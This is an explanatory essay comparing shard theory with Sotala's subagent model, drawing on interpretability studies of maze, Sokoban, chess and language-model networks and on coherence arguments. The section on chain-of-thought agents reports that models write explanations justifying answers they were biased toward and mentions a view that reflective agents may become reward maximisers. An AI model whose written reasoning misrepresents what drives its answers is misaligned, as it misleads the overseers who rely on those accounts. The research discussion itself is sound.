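Some accounts of shard theory distinguish shards from subagents by whether they search. In these accounts, a subagent is something like a small rational agent, while a shard by default only carries out strategies it has learned through reinforcement and may be inactive most of the time. When a critic of shard theory drew this contrast, Sotala objected that his own subagents work much like shards. He said that they send bids shaped by past reward, that they can be inactive for long periods, and that the habitual ones do very little planning. The critic found "habitual subagent" an odd phrase, since an agent presumably has some goal. Sotala had already begun to favor the terms "subsystems" and "parts" for that reason, and would have renamed his series of essays if he had thought of a better name.

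Most of this dispute is about what "subagent" means. In formal work on AI, such as John Wentworth's on committees of subagents, each subagent has preferences that it pursues consistently. Sotala uses the word for almost any component with a distinct influence, and in one short definition even allows that subagents may be passive sets of beliefs that a single system accesses one at a time. Pope and Turner would call the phone habit a shard or a subshard, and both theories imply that the habit will persist for a while after the phone stops showing anything interesting.

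The two theories differ substantively over the planner. Pope and Turner have shards influence which plan the planner settles on. In Sotala's model, the planner is one bidder among several, and a protector can block a plan that the planner has already chosen. Eric's planner could therefore rate refusing as best for years while Eric went on agreeing. If his fear were a scoring bias on a shared planner, it would lower the rating of refusal, and while he was afraid he would no longer judge that he ought to refuse. People often say that they know what they should do but can't bring themselves to do it, which fits Sotala's model better. However, shard theory also allows for action biases that bypass the planner, and these would explain such reports equally well.

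The theories also differ over where the parts' aims come from. Evolution can supply a subagent's aim, whereas in shard theory reward builds every shard during a person's life, from a few innate reactions and a learning process. Twin studies show that many traits people might call values, including political attitudes, are partly heritable. Shard theorists reply that genes could affect these traits indirectly, for instance by changing how readily a brain region learns, just as mathematical ability can be heritable even though evolution had no reason to hard-code mathematics. This is possible, but it makes shard theory harder to test in people, because such indirect effects could explain almost any inherited difference in values.

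### Do shards have private world models?

Whether each part has its own beliefs is also a question of fact, however we use the word "subagent". The shard theorists guess that even the most advanced shards have no private world model they can consult in relative isolation from the rest, though the theorists say they know fairly little about how advanced shards behave.

Sotala thinks separate world models are plausible. Therapies such as IFS seem to bring out parts with different beliefs. Emotions also affect what people remember, so someone who is upset recalls bad things more easily than good ones. If different emotions also activate different shards, the shards active in each mood will have different information available.

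Psychologists distinguish this effect, mood-congruent memory, from mood-dependent memory, in which people who learned something while sad recall it better when they are sad again, even if the material itself isn't sad. Mood-dependent memory would be better evidence for separate stores of knowledge, but it has proved much less reliable. Gordon Bower reported striking early demonstrations, but he and John Mayer failed to replicate the effect in 1985. Eric Eich and others later found it mainly when moods were strong and people had to recall, without prompts, things they had thought up themselves.

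Sotala's example is of the better-supported kind, but it doesn't show that shards have private beliefs. Suppose someone puts their chance of enjoying a picnic at 80% when happy but 50% when upset, because being upset brings rainy picnics to mind. While they are upset, a shard for company and a shard for food might both be active and both respond to the 50% estimate. The person would then have one world model, whose estimates change with mood. To show that the shards had separate models, an experimenter would need to find them responding to different estimates at the same time.

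Sotala's other evidence comes from a theory of choice by Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy. They propose that someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar retrieves memories that bear on the value of each, such as how chocolate tasted or a grandmother's apple pie. The memories are stored in different parts of the brain and must pass one at a time through a narrow connection to the neurons that add up the evidence, so the choice takes time. Sotala suggests that each of these memory networks is a miniature world model and also a shard, or an important part of one. The network that stores the sweetness of juice predicts what happens when the child drinks it, but has no information about when adults expect a "thank you".

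The general claim that memory contributes to such choices has held up fairly well. Bakkour and colleagues (2019), including Shadlen and Shohamy, found that people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, which is needed to form and retrieve memories of events, chose between snacks more slowly and less consistently than other people. Their judgements about what they saw were not impaired in this way.

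But a stored memory is a very small world model. The memory that juice is sweet can't predict whether the pouch is behind the sofa, or whether a chair would help the child reach it. A shard would have to draw on other memories to plan a route to the juice, so it would use much the same knowledge as every other shard. In Shadlen and Shohamy's theory, the memories also feed into a common total instead of supporting separate plans.

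Their theory suggests how a shard could lack information stored elsewhere in the brain. Suppose 20 memories bear on a decision and a person retrieves five at random before choosing. Each memory then has only a 25% chance of affecting the choice. Alice might convert if she goes to church with her religious boyfriend. She could know everything needed to predict this and still not predict it when deciding whether to go on Sunday, without any of her shards hiding information from the others.

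Udell's *Shard Theory* allows for more lasting separation. Shards can have some of their own circuits for detecting features of the world, and an adult's large shards have "richer world-models" than a baby's. On this view, two shards could share the circuits that recognise people but have separate ones for judging whether a person is trustworthy. Changing the network's representation of who is in the room would then affect both shards, while changing one shard's estimate of trust would affect only that shard. This arrangement fits the human evidence at least as well as fully private models do. Because feature detectors take a lot of training to learn, most shards would probably share the basic ones, but a shard trained heavily by reward in one narrow setting might well develop detectors that no other shard uses.

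### Does adding agents explain anything?

Critics of IFS say that dividing a person into many small people explains nothing, because each small person's behaviour then needs the same explanation as the original's. They would accept an explanation in which brains have modules for certain kinds of behaviour, such as hiding, or in which evolution biases everyone towards learning them. They would replace Sabby with a learned model that predicts heartbreak from closeness, along with other processes that act on the prediction. The choice affects how someone would try to change, because a person can revise a passive model but might have to persuade an agent to change itself.

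These critics also think they can explain procrastination without agency, by supposing that the brain starts several programs at once and that consciousness helps manage the conflicts between them. Talk of parts may even do harm, because someone who says that another part of them wants to surf the web can feel superior to that part and go on surfing.

A partial defence is that describing a system in terms of goals can be useful even when everyone knows how it works. In one reinforcement learning set-up, engineers trained a separate component, called a Blocker, to recognise actions that a human overseer would disapprove of and prevent the main learner from taking them. Describing the two as subagents with different aims is convenient and misleads nobody about what the Blocker is. Some people who call their procrastination stupid also find it helpful to ask what the procrastinating part might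 be right about.

The objection is decisive only against theories whose parts are as capable as the person they are supposed to explain. Sotala's habits and most of Pope and Turner's shards are much simpler than a person, so describing a person's behaviour as the result of many of them does explain something. The objection applies more strongly to Udell's large shards, which negotiate and scheme.

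Another critic agrees with most of shard theory but says little of it is new. The critic argues that nearly all of its true claims had appeared before, mainly in theories of the brain as a predictor and in work on minds with multiple agents, and that its novel claims are mostly confused. In the critic's view, the new vocabulary also makes the older research harder to find, and the forum's readers may give more credit for reinventing an idea than for pointing to existing work. The critic grants that the word "shard" brought these ideas to many people working on AI safety.

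The resemblance to Sotala's bidding subsystems supports the complaint about novelty, since his essay appeared three years before Pope and Turner's. Some readers concluded more favourably from the lamprey that shard theory had independently arrived at an account of choice that neuroscientists already accepted. But the shared vocabulary is weak confirmation, because lamprey brains select among behaviours, while shard theory's distinctive claims are about how reward builds the shards that bid.

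### When parts make up an agent

One way to get past the argument over homunculi is to treat agency as something that increases as simple parts combine. Heuristics could form small, slightly goal-directed groups, and those groups could form larger ones that pursue outcomes more flexibly. For example, various habits of caring about particular people might combine into a general concern for everyone's welfare, which could then guide plans that none of the original habits would have produced. Supporters of this idea think shard theorists, by insisting that shards are not full subagents, have neglected the theory's most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from shards.

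Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) have studied the composition of agents mathematically, representing each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The exponential rule for combining shards' bids can be read in the same way. Since it adds the scores before taking the exponential, it multiplies together the probabilities that each shard would produce alone and then rescales them to add up to 1. If each shard has half the weight, the combined probability of an outcome *o* is

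P(*o*) ∝ √(P₁(*o*) · P₂(*o*))

Suppose a juice-shard acting alone would bring about juice with company 90% of the time, juice alone 9% and company alone 1%. A sociable shard acting alone would bring about juice with company 90% of the time, company alone 9% and juice alone 1%. Multiplying the two shards' probabilities for each outcome and taking the square root gives 0.9 for juice with company and 0.03 for each of the others. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the combined agent gets juice with company about 94% of the time and each of the other outcomes about 3%.

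Suppose a shard values an outcome at the logarithm of the probability it would give that outcome, so that it most values the outcomes it makes most likely. Each shard then does better in combination than alone. The juice-shard's average value is −0.36 alone and −0.32 in combination, and the sociable shard gains the same amount. Both gain because the combined agent more often gets the outcome they both rate highest.

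Now suppose each shard on its own would get only its favourite 90% of the time, both shards' favourites 9% of the time, and only the other's favourite 1% of the time. The combined agent gets each of these three outcomes about a third of the time, and each shard's average value falls from −0.36 to about −2.4.

Two shards that differ cannot both gain when there are only two possible outcomes. The combined probability of juice lies between the probabilities that the two shards would give it alone. If both favour juice, the one that favours it more strongly loses, and if they favour different outcomes, both lose. A compromise that benefits both therefore requires a third possibility, such as the baby's plan of pointing at the pouch.

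This mathematics applies to action biases, plan biases and subagents, because each can be represented by the probabilities it would produce. A juice-shard's average value can rise when it is combined with other parts, even if it has no beliefs and has not agreed to anything. The calculation shows when parts fit together well enough to form a larger agent, but we still have to look at how a part produces its bids to find out whether it searches or has its own world model.

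## What experiments on trained networks show

Researchers can record a trained network's internal activity, copy part of it from one situation into another, or overwrite a single number and see what the network does next. Several teams have used these methods on networks that solve mazes, push boxes, play chess or write verse. Most of these teams wanted to know whether a network plans at all. The dispute about shards also concerns whether a network's goals share one planning process or have separate ones.

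### The cheese and the corner

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained a network in randomly generated mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. They always put the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so heading for the corner earned much the same reward as heading for the cheese. Training therefore did little to favour one over the other.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what this network does when the cheese is away from the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the others, it often went toward the corner and sometimes reached neither.

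Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using the distance from the cheese to the corner and both the walking and straight-line distances from the fork to the cheese. Straight-line distance mattered even when walking distance was the same, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the network more than cheese that was the same walk away but further in a straight line. A planner that only counted steps would treat the two alike. This fits a shard that becomes active when cheese is close by in the picture.

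Much of the network's activity is arranged in grids called channels, each laid out like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network had a peak of activity wherever the cheese was. They copied the activity in those 11 channels from one maze into another. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

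Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in channel 55, also often sent the network to the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese. This edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

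The edit shows only that some later process takes a location and produces moves toward it, and that cheese normally supplies the location. This doesn't establish that the network has a cheese-shard that plans, since a heat-seeking missile also steers toward a target without planning. To count as planning, the process would have to predict where moves lead and reject the ones that lead nowhere useful. Changing the target can't test for this, because a well-trained steering habit would follow the new target too. A better test, as with the mouse on the ice, would change what the moves do, for example by making "left" take the network right.

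The team could also change the two attractions separately. When it measured the difference that the presence of cheese made to the network's activity and subtracted it, the network became much less likely to turn toward the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the network more likely to go there. Making both edits at once produced both effects, although the researchers had expected the edits to interfere with each other.

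These results are decent evidence for two influences that depend on context, as shard theory predicts, and against one fixed goal. They are weak evidence on whether those influences are subagents or biases on a shared planner. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the edit seems to have removed a belief about the cheese rather than a desire for it. The cheese and corner influences could still share all of their route-finding, or none of it.

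The result may also not generalize. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the network, with the cheese confined to regions of different sizes, and even the version with the largest region sometimes went to the corner. But all 15 were the same type of network, trained with the same method. A critic offered to bet that DreamerV3, a learning system that builds an explicit world model, would find the cheese more than 90% of the time after the same training. If the critic is right, the divided goals might be a weakness of this training method that better methods would remove.

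### Pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It is a good test of planning because the player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games that repeats its computation several times before each move and carries its memory over from one move to the next. It had no built-in world model or search procedure, but it played as if it planned, and it solved more levels when it had to wait a few steps before moving.

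Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of this design and looked for the plan inside it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activity as input, to predict which way the network would push a box from each square. The probe was right more than 90% of the time up to 50 steps ahead. When they edited the activity so that the probe predicted a different direction, the push often changed too. The network also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. Its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times, so the circling seems to give it time to finish the plan.

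They found no sign that the network held rival plans at the same time or compared their values, though they had low confidence in this. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) later did find rival plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they watched the plan form and saw several routes growing at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a shorter route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one.

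Bush and colleagues then tested whether the plan controlled the moves. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long route. In each level, they edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as part of the plan. When they edited the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of the player levels, and the box took it in 80.6% of the box levels. Random edits of about the same size had this effect in 27.8% of the player levels and 4.1% of the box levels.

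Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of a path. For instance, high activity at a square in a "box down" channel means the network will push a box down from there. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

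A plan starts as a little activity next to each box and each target, set off by the picture of the level. The connections between channels then copy that activity one square further along in the same direction, or more weakly round a corner. A wall adds negative activity, which the same connections carry back along the path, wiping out its last few steps and letting another route grow. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active, so the network can represent two rival plans and normally has a way to choose between them. In Sotala's account, the basal ganglia settle bids in much the same way.

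The plans for different boxes are partly separate. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one set of channels stores the later push while another carries out the earlier one. But the same connections extend the path of every box. The network therefore makes several plans with one planner, as we would expect if shards were biases on a shared planner.

The evidence for a shared planner is weaker than it looks. This type of network applies the same connections at every square by design, and the boxes all look alike, so training had little chance to produce a separate planner for each box. The boxes also all serve the single purpose of solving the level. Separate planners would be most likely to develop in a network that had to choose between things as different as juice and company, and this network never had to.

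The Sokoban results matter much more for another part of the dispute, which is whether reward can build a planner. Shard theory depends on this, and earlier accounts only sketched how it might happen. The Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone. Its design helped, since a grid of repeated computations suits a puzzle on a grid, and Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. They did find signs of planning in a network of another type and in a version of Pac-Man.

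The Sokoban network's preference for short routes fits none of the usual descriptions of a shard. The network learned this preference because each step slightly reduces its reward, but Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the path channels that represents the length of a route. Short and long routes grow at the same speed, so shorter ones connect box to target first and are chosen. The preference is part of how the planner runs, so there is no separate shard that favours short routes.

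### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, combines that network with a separate search program, as MuZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead without the search program, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker one couldn't.

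The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. In each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, in a way that changed the best move. They then copied the activity at one square from the altered position into the original. Copying the activity at the square where the player would move a piece on their next turn, two moves later, lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to bring a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among squares with no special role, even the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe could also read the later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy.

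Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it takes more than one line into account. When a position offered two good lines, disturbing the squares used in one often led the network to choose the other. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they were faint by then.

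Different parts of the network do this work in different positions. One component matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then responds on a different square. Others matter most when the player recaptures on the same square. These components specialise in patterns of captures rather than in goals, and the goal is to win in every case. They could be called separate planners, but this division doesn't support the idea of shards that plan for different ends.

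A later study of the same network is more relevant to shards. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network favoured after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not, sometimes even when the move was part of a forced checkmate. They repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and got much the same results as before, so the network was still working out the right continuation.

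The network failed these puzzles because its last layers favoured safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. A separate output of the network estimates who will win, and in 97% of cases that estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activity near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

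This looks like an action bias that overrides a planner's output. A plan bias against danger would have responded to the predicted checkmate, and a cautious subagent that looked ahead would presumably have found the checkmate too. The closest match among earlier theories is Sotala's account of Eric, whose protector overrides his planner. Caution is a good habit in ordinary games, and the network seems to apply it even in rare positions where it is a mistake.

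It is less clear how far this carries over to shards. Sandmann and colleagues didn't find out exactly how the network implements its caution, and they tested the causes in only one network. Pope and Turner's definition also requires shards to form from a network's own reinforcement events, but this network learned by imitating the choices of a search program. Still, the result shows that finding a planner inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. More planning can help, because the engine found the right moves again when the researchers restored the external search program and let it run long enough, although the bias meant that the search needed more computation.

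### Choosing a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal workings of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, so it could in principle produce a rhyming couplet by choosing the rhyme only at the end of the second line. Anthropic says its researchers expected roughly this. Its example is a couplet about a man who sees a carrot. The first line ends with "grab it", and the second has to rhyme with that and make sense.

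The researchers found that possible rhymes such as "rabbit" became active inside the model at the line break, before it began writing the second line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", the next best rhyme, and when they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the model chose "jaguar", which suits a line about hunger but doesn't rhyme.

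When these edits removed the rhyme, the model still found an ending that made sense. The simplest explanation is that both influences affect a single choice of word, with the rhyme supplying candidates and the meaning helping to select among them. That favours biases on a shared process. But the experiment covers only one word at the end of one line, and it doesn't rule out that the model prepares for rhyme and sense separately before combining them. The model also learned most of what it knows about verse by predicting text, so these influences are shards only in a loose sense.

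Later studies examined how common such planning is. *What's the Plan?* (2026) found circuits similar to Haiku's in other language models, and showed that simple steering methods can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many of them. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard, under which a model is planning only if the same internal representation causes both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For instance, a representation of "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a", and removing it changes what they write. In couplets, the models often picked out a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned the rest of the line far ahead.

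### Agents that write out their plans

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, can contain a whole plan, with alternatives and reasons for rejecting them. It is also a workspace shared by the model's different motivations. Suppose an agent has to book a trip that is both cheap and comfortable. If a concern for comfort leads it to write "take the direct flight", that sentence becomes input to everything the agent computes next, including any computation that favours saving money.

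This makes it much easier to run the earlier test for separate memory, which clears the shared workspace halfway through a task. An experimenter can delete the plan from the text and run the model again from there. A standard model's only record of its earlier steps is the text and some stored calculations, which also depend on the text. If the agent still goes back to the direct flight, it must have worked the plan out again or found it outside the text, such as in a file it saved earlier.

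So no part of such an agent can privately remember a plan from one step to the next unless it hides the plan in something the agent writes. This follows from how the models work, not from an experiment, but it is a fairly strong reason to doubt that their goals belong to full subagents. A goal might still have its own search within a single step. The chess network shows that a network can do a lot of look-ahead in one pass, without writing any text.

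The text an agent writes is not a complete record of what it is doing. *What's the Plan?* cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models toward wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations justifying those answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported the same kind of problem in newer models trained to reason. If a model wrote an explanation to support an answer, it must already have had the answer in some form.

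The same doubt applies here as to Alice's reasons for going to church. A simple bias toward one answer would make supporting sentences more likely than opposing ones, even if no component predicts how the rest of the model will react. With a model, though, researchers could look for such a prediction, change it and see whether the excuses change too.

Written reasoning might also change how many goals an agent ends up with. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant argues that shard theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well but is a poor guide to later ones, because more intelligence and reflection will tend to turn them into maximisers of some goal, possibly reward itself. The thread offers no experiments to support this opinion, but an agent can do this kind of reflection in its chain of thought. If it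 can write "I keep choosing comfort when I read the reviews and price when I look at the budget", it can then write a rule for settling the conflict and follow it as long as the rule stays in the text.

### An experiment with cheese and coins

None of the experiments described so far gives a network two goals that depend on the same belief. The maze network has two attractions, but a false belief about where the cheese is would affect only one of them, however we interpret the network. The Sokoban and chess networks have elaborate plans but only one overall goal. An experiment on a network with both elaborate plans and more than one goal would be feasible with current methods.

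Researchers could train a network in mazes where it earns reward for reaching cheese in some episodes and coins in others. The cheese or coin would be behind a wall, and the network could reach it by a short route through a gate, which is sometimes shut, or by a longer route around the wall. After training, the researchers would use only the cheese episodes to look inside the network for what makes cheese attractive, what represents the gate as shut, and what works out the route. They would then change each of these in turn and see what happens when the network goes for a coin.

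| Change, located using cheese episodes | Plan biases on a shared planner | Planning shards with a shared world model | Subagents with their own world models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the value of cheese | Still seeks coins | Still seeks coins | Still seeks coins |
| Make an open gate seem shut | Goes the long way to coins | Goes the long way to coins | Takes the short route to coins |
| Disable the route-finding | Can't find a way to coins | Still finds a way to coins | Still finds a way to coins |

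The first change corresponds to outcome devaluation in rats, except that the researchers alter the value directly. All three readings predict the same result, so this test can't distinguish them, but it is needed to show that there are two influences to compare. If the network stopped pursuing coins as well, it would have no separate cheese-shard. The researchers would also need a probe to confirm that the network still represents where the cheese is. Otherwise they might only have hidden the cheese from it, as Mini and colleagues often did.

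The second change tests whether the goals share a belief about the gate. Suppose that with the gate open, the log odds of taking the short route are 2 for both goals, a probability of about 88%, and that actually shutting the gate lowers them to −2, or about 12%. If the edit lowers them to −1.6 for cheese and −1.4 for coins, the two goals almost certainly use the same information about the gate. If it lowers them to −1.6 for cheese but only to 1.6 for coins, the cheese goal mostly uses separate information.

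The size of the effect on the cheese episodes also matters. In this example, the edit produces a drop of 3.6, which is 90% of the drop from actually shutting the gate, so it has reached nearly everything that the cheese's influence relies on. An edit that produced a drop of only 1 would be a bad basis for any conclusion, since coins might seem unaffected only because it missed another copy of the belief.

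Only the third change can distinguish plan biases from planning shards that share a world model, like the diamond-shard in Turner's story. It is also the hardest to get right, because damage to the network's vision or movement would stop it from reaching coins whichever account is correct. The researchers could check for such damage by putting a coin right next to the network. If it takes that coin but can't find its way to a distant one, they have probably disabled only its planning.

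The design of the network should leave both outcomes possible. A network like the one that plays Sokoban uses the same connections at every square, but its channels can still do different jobs, so training could produce separate path channels for cheese and coins. The researchers could also repeat the tests on copies of the network saved at intervals during training, as Bush and colleagues did to track how the Sokoban plans emerged. If route-finding for cheese and coins were separate early on and shared later, that would suggest that the planner grew out of the shards. If it were shared from the start, the shards would more likely have developed around an existing planner.

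## How coherent an agent made of shards would be

An agent is coherent if its choices in different contexts are consistent enough that it doesn't defeat its own aims or spend resources only to end up where it began. An agent made of shards might be incoherent because different shards influence its choices at different times. But people's moods and impulses change too, and most people manage reasonably well. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala describes coherence as a readiness to switch to a better strategy on learning that one exists. He notes that several experiments on inconsistent choices use different wordings of a question for different groups, and that they work less well when the same people see both, because many notice the inconsistency. An agent may therefore become more coherent just by comparing its own choices.

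### Paying to go in circles

The baby who wants both juice and company shows how much an agent could lose. With juice in view, grabbing the pouch (plan A) scores 1.9 and playing with the adult (plan B) scores 1.2. With the adult in view, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.8. Suppose an older child with the same shards holds an afternoon ticket for one of these plans and can pay a fee worth 0.1 at any time to swap it for a ticket for the other.

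The child starts with a ticket for A. When the adult comes into view, B is worth 0.7 more than A to the child, so it pays to swap. When the adult leaves and the juice comes into view, A is worth 0.7 more than B, so the child pays to swap back. Each cycle costs 0.2 and leaves the child with the ticket it started with. After ten cycles the child has spent 2, which is more than plan A is worth to it even with juice in view. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. If both shards kept their average weight of 1.5 in every context, A and B would tie and the child would have no reason to pay for either swap.

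Preferences that change with context can be reasonable. Someone who pays to exchange a coat for a T-shirt when the weather warms up gets something for the money. The child's payments are a pure loss because what the child sees in the morning has no bearing on how the afternoon will go.

If the child's shards are action biases, the size of the fee may make no difference. A habit of handing over the ticket whenever the adult appears would continue at a fee of 5 until the losses weakened it. Or the child might never start exchanging tickets, since that is a new action that no reward has strengthened.

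Plan biases take the fee into account, so the child won't pay more than 0.7 for a swap. Whether it pays at all depends on how far ahead the shared planner looks. Suppose the world model predicts that the juice will come back into view and that the child will then swap back. With the adult in view, swapping scores 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9 and keeping the ticket scores 1.1, so the child keeps it. Looking ahead stops the cycle, even though the child's preferences still change with what it sees.

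With those preferences, the child would also pay up to 0.7, while the adult is in view, to exchange its ticket for a B ticket that it could never swap back. A child with fixed weights would pay nothing to lose the option of swapping. Pope similarly argues on AXRP that someone who gave fixed values to Oreos and fitness would balance the two and have no reason to hide the Oreos.

Shards that can plan could end the cycle by agreeing on plan C, in which the child points at the pouch and the adult fetches it, since C scores 2.1 in either context. They could also make things worse. If the juice-shard gives up 0.3 to keep the adult out of sight and the sociable shard gives up 0.3 to hide the pouch, the child loses as much in one round as in three cycles of swapping. Shards that can plan are coherent together only if they can also reach an agreement and keep it.

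### A committee with vetoes

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) revisits John Wentworth's 2019 argument that a group of subagents can avoid exploitation without having the preferences of a single rational agent.

His example was a committee of two choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. Either can veto any change. If the committee has a plain cheese pizza, it will accept either topping. After that, the first member would veto a swap from pepperoni to mushrooms and the second would veto the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has.

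An agent that was indifferent between the two pizzas would swap pepperoni for mushroom if someone added a small coin. The committee would still refuse, as long as the first member cares more about pepperoni than about the coin. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete, because the committee neither prefers one of the pizzas nor is indifferent between them.

A money pump can't work on the committee if both members also care about money, because the committee only accepts trades that leave each member at least as well off. No series of such trades can return it to the original pizza with less money. Wentworth also argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences could be described as a committee of this kind. This claim is about the system's choices, and a system can choose exactly as a committee would without having any members inside it.

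The ticket-swapping child isn't such a committee. Changing from A to B lowers the chance of juice from 0.9 to 0.2, so a juice-shard with a veto would block the swap, and the child would keep its first ticket all day. In the swap cycle, the juice-shard has less weight than its rival when the adult is in view, and in other situations it may not be active at all. The members of Wentworth's committee can always veto a change, whereas shards are by definition active only in some contexts. Even one of Sotala's protectors can block a plan only while it is active.

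### Agreeing before the draw

Wentworth later changed his mind. He and Lorell argue that committee members have a reason to give up some of their vetoes, and that doing so turns the committee into a single agent with complete preferences.

In this version of the example, John and David share a pizza and each has a veto. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can get stuck. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. So they agree in advance that each will sometimes waive his veto, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes end up with pepperoni instead of mushroom, which is worth 1 more to each of them.

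The juice-shard and the sociable shard could make a similar bargain. Suppose each has a veto, and the child is equally likely to start with plan A or plan B. From A, the juice-shard vetoes a move to plan C because the chance of juice would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. From B, the sociable shard vetoes the move because the chance of company would fall from 0.8 to 0.7. With these vetoes in place, the overall chance is 0.55 for juice and 0.45 for company. Plan C offers 0.7 of each, so both shards do better if they agree in advance to accept C from either starting plan.

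If the odds were 90% for A, the juice-shard would refuse that agreement, because it would already have a 0.83 chance of juice. The two shards could still make a partial agreement, in which the sociable shard always accepts C in place of B and the juice-shard accepts C in place of A one time in ten. The chance of juice would then rise from 0.83 to about 0.86, and the chance of company from 0.17 to about 0.21.

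Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. Their pizza-eaters ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they make the agreement. The value of holding a particular pizza may also change as the members learn what other people will offer. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that suit both, though they might be able to make bets or buy insurance instead.

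A more basic problem for shards would be keeping the agreement. The juice-shard gains from it on average but loses whenever the draw gives A. Unless something holds it to the agreement, it will use its veto when that happens.

Training could produce the same result without any bargain. Wentworth and Lorell point out that evolution or gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, might shape the preferences beforehand. Suppose the child starts with A and B equally often, and earns 1 for juice and 1 for company. Accepting C earns 1.4 on average, and keeping either A or B earns 1.0, so reward strengthens the choice of C in both situations. This would work even on action biases, which can't bargain, but only in situations that occur in training, and only if the child sometimes tries C.

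### What the theorems assume

Many writers on AI safety have claimed that mathematics guarantees a result like this. They say there are theorems showing that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility risks choosing a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available one. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the results usually cited and found that none of them proves that claim.

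| Result | What it assumes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Complete and transitive preferences that also satisfy two axioms about gambles | The agent's choices can be represented as maximising expected utility |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that determine which bets the agent accepts | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss |
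| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy that no other policy beats in every respect maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities |

Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The first result doesn't involve losses or exploitation. The second does, but it restricts beliefs rather than preferences. The third assumes complete preferences, which the pizza committee lacks.

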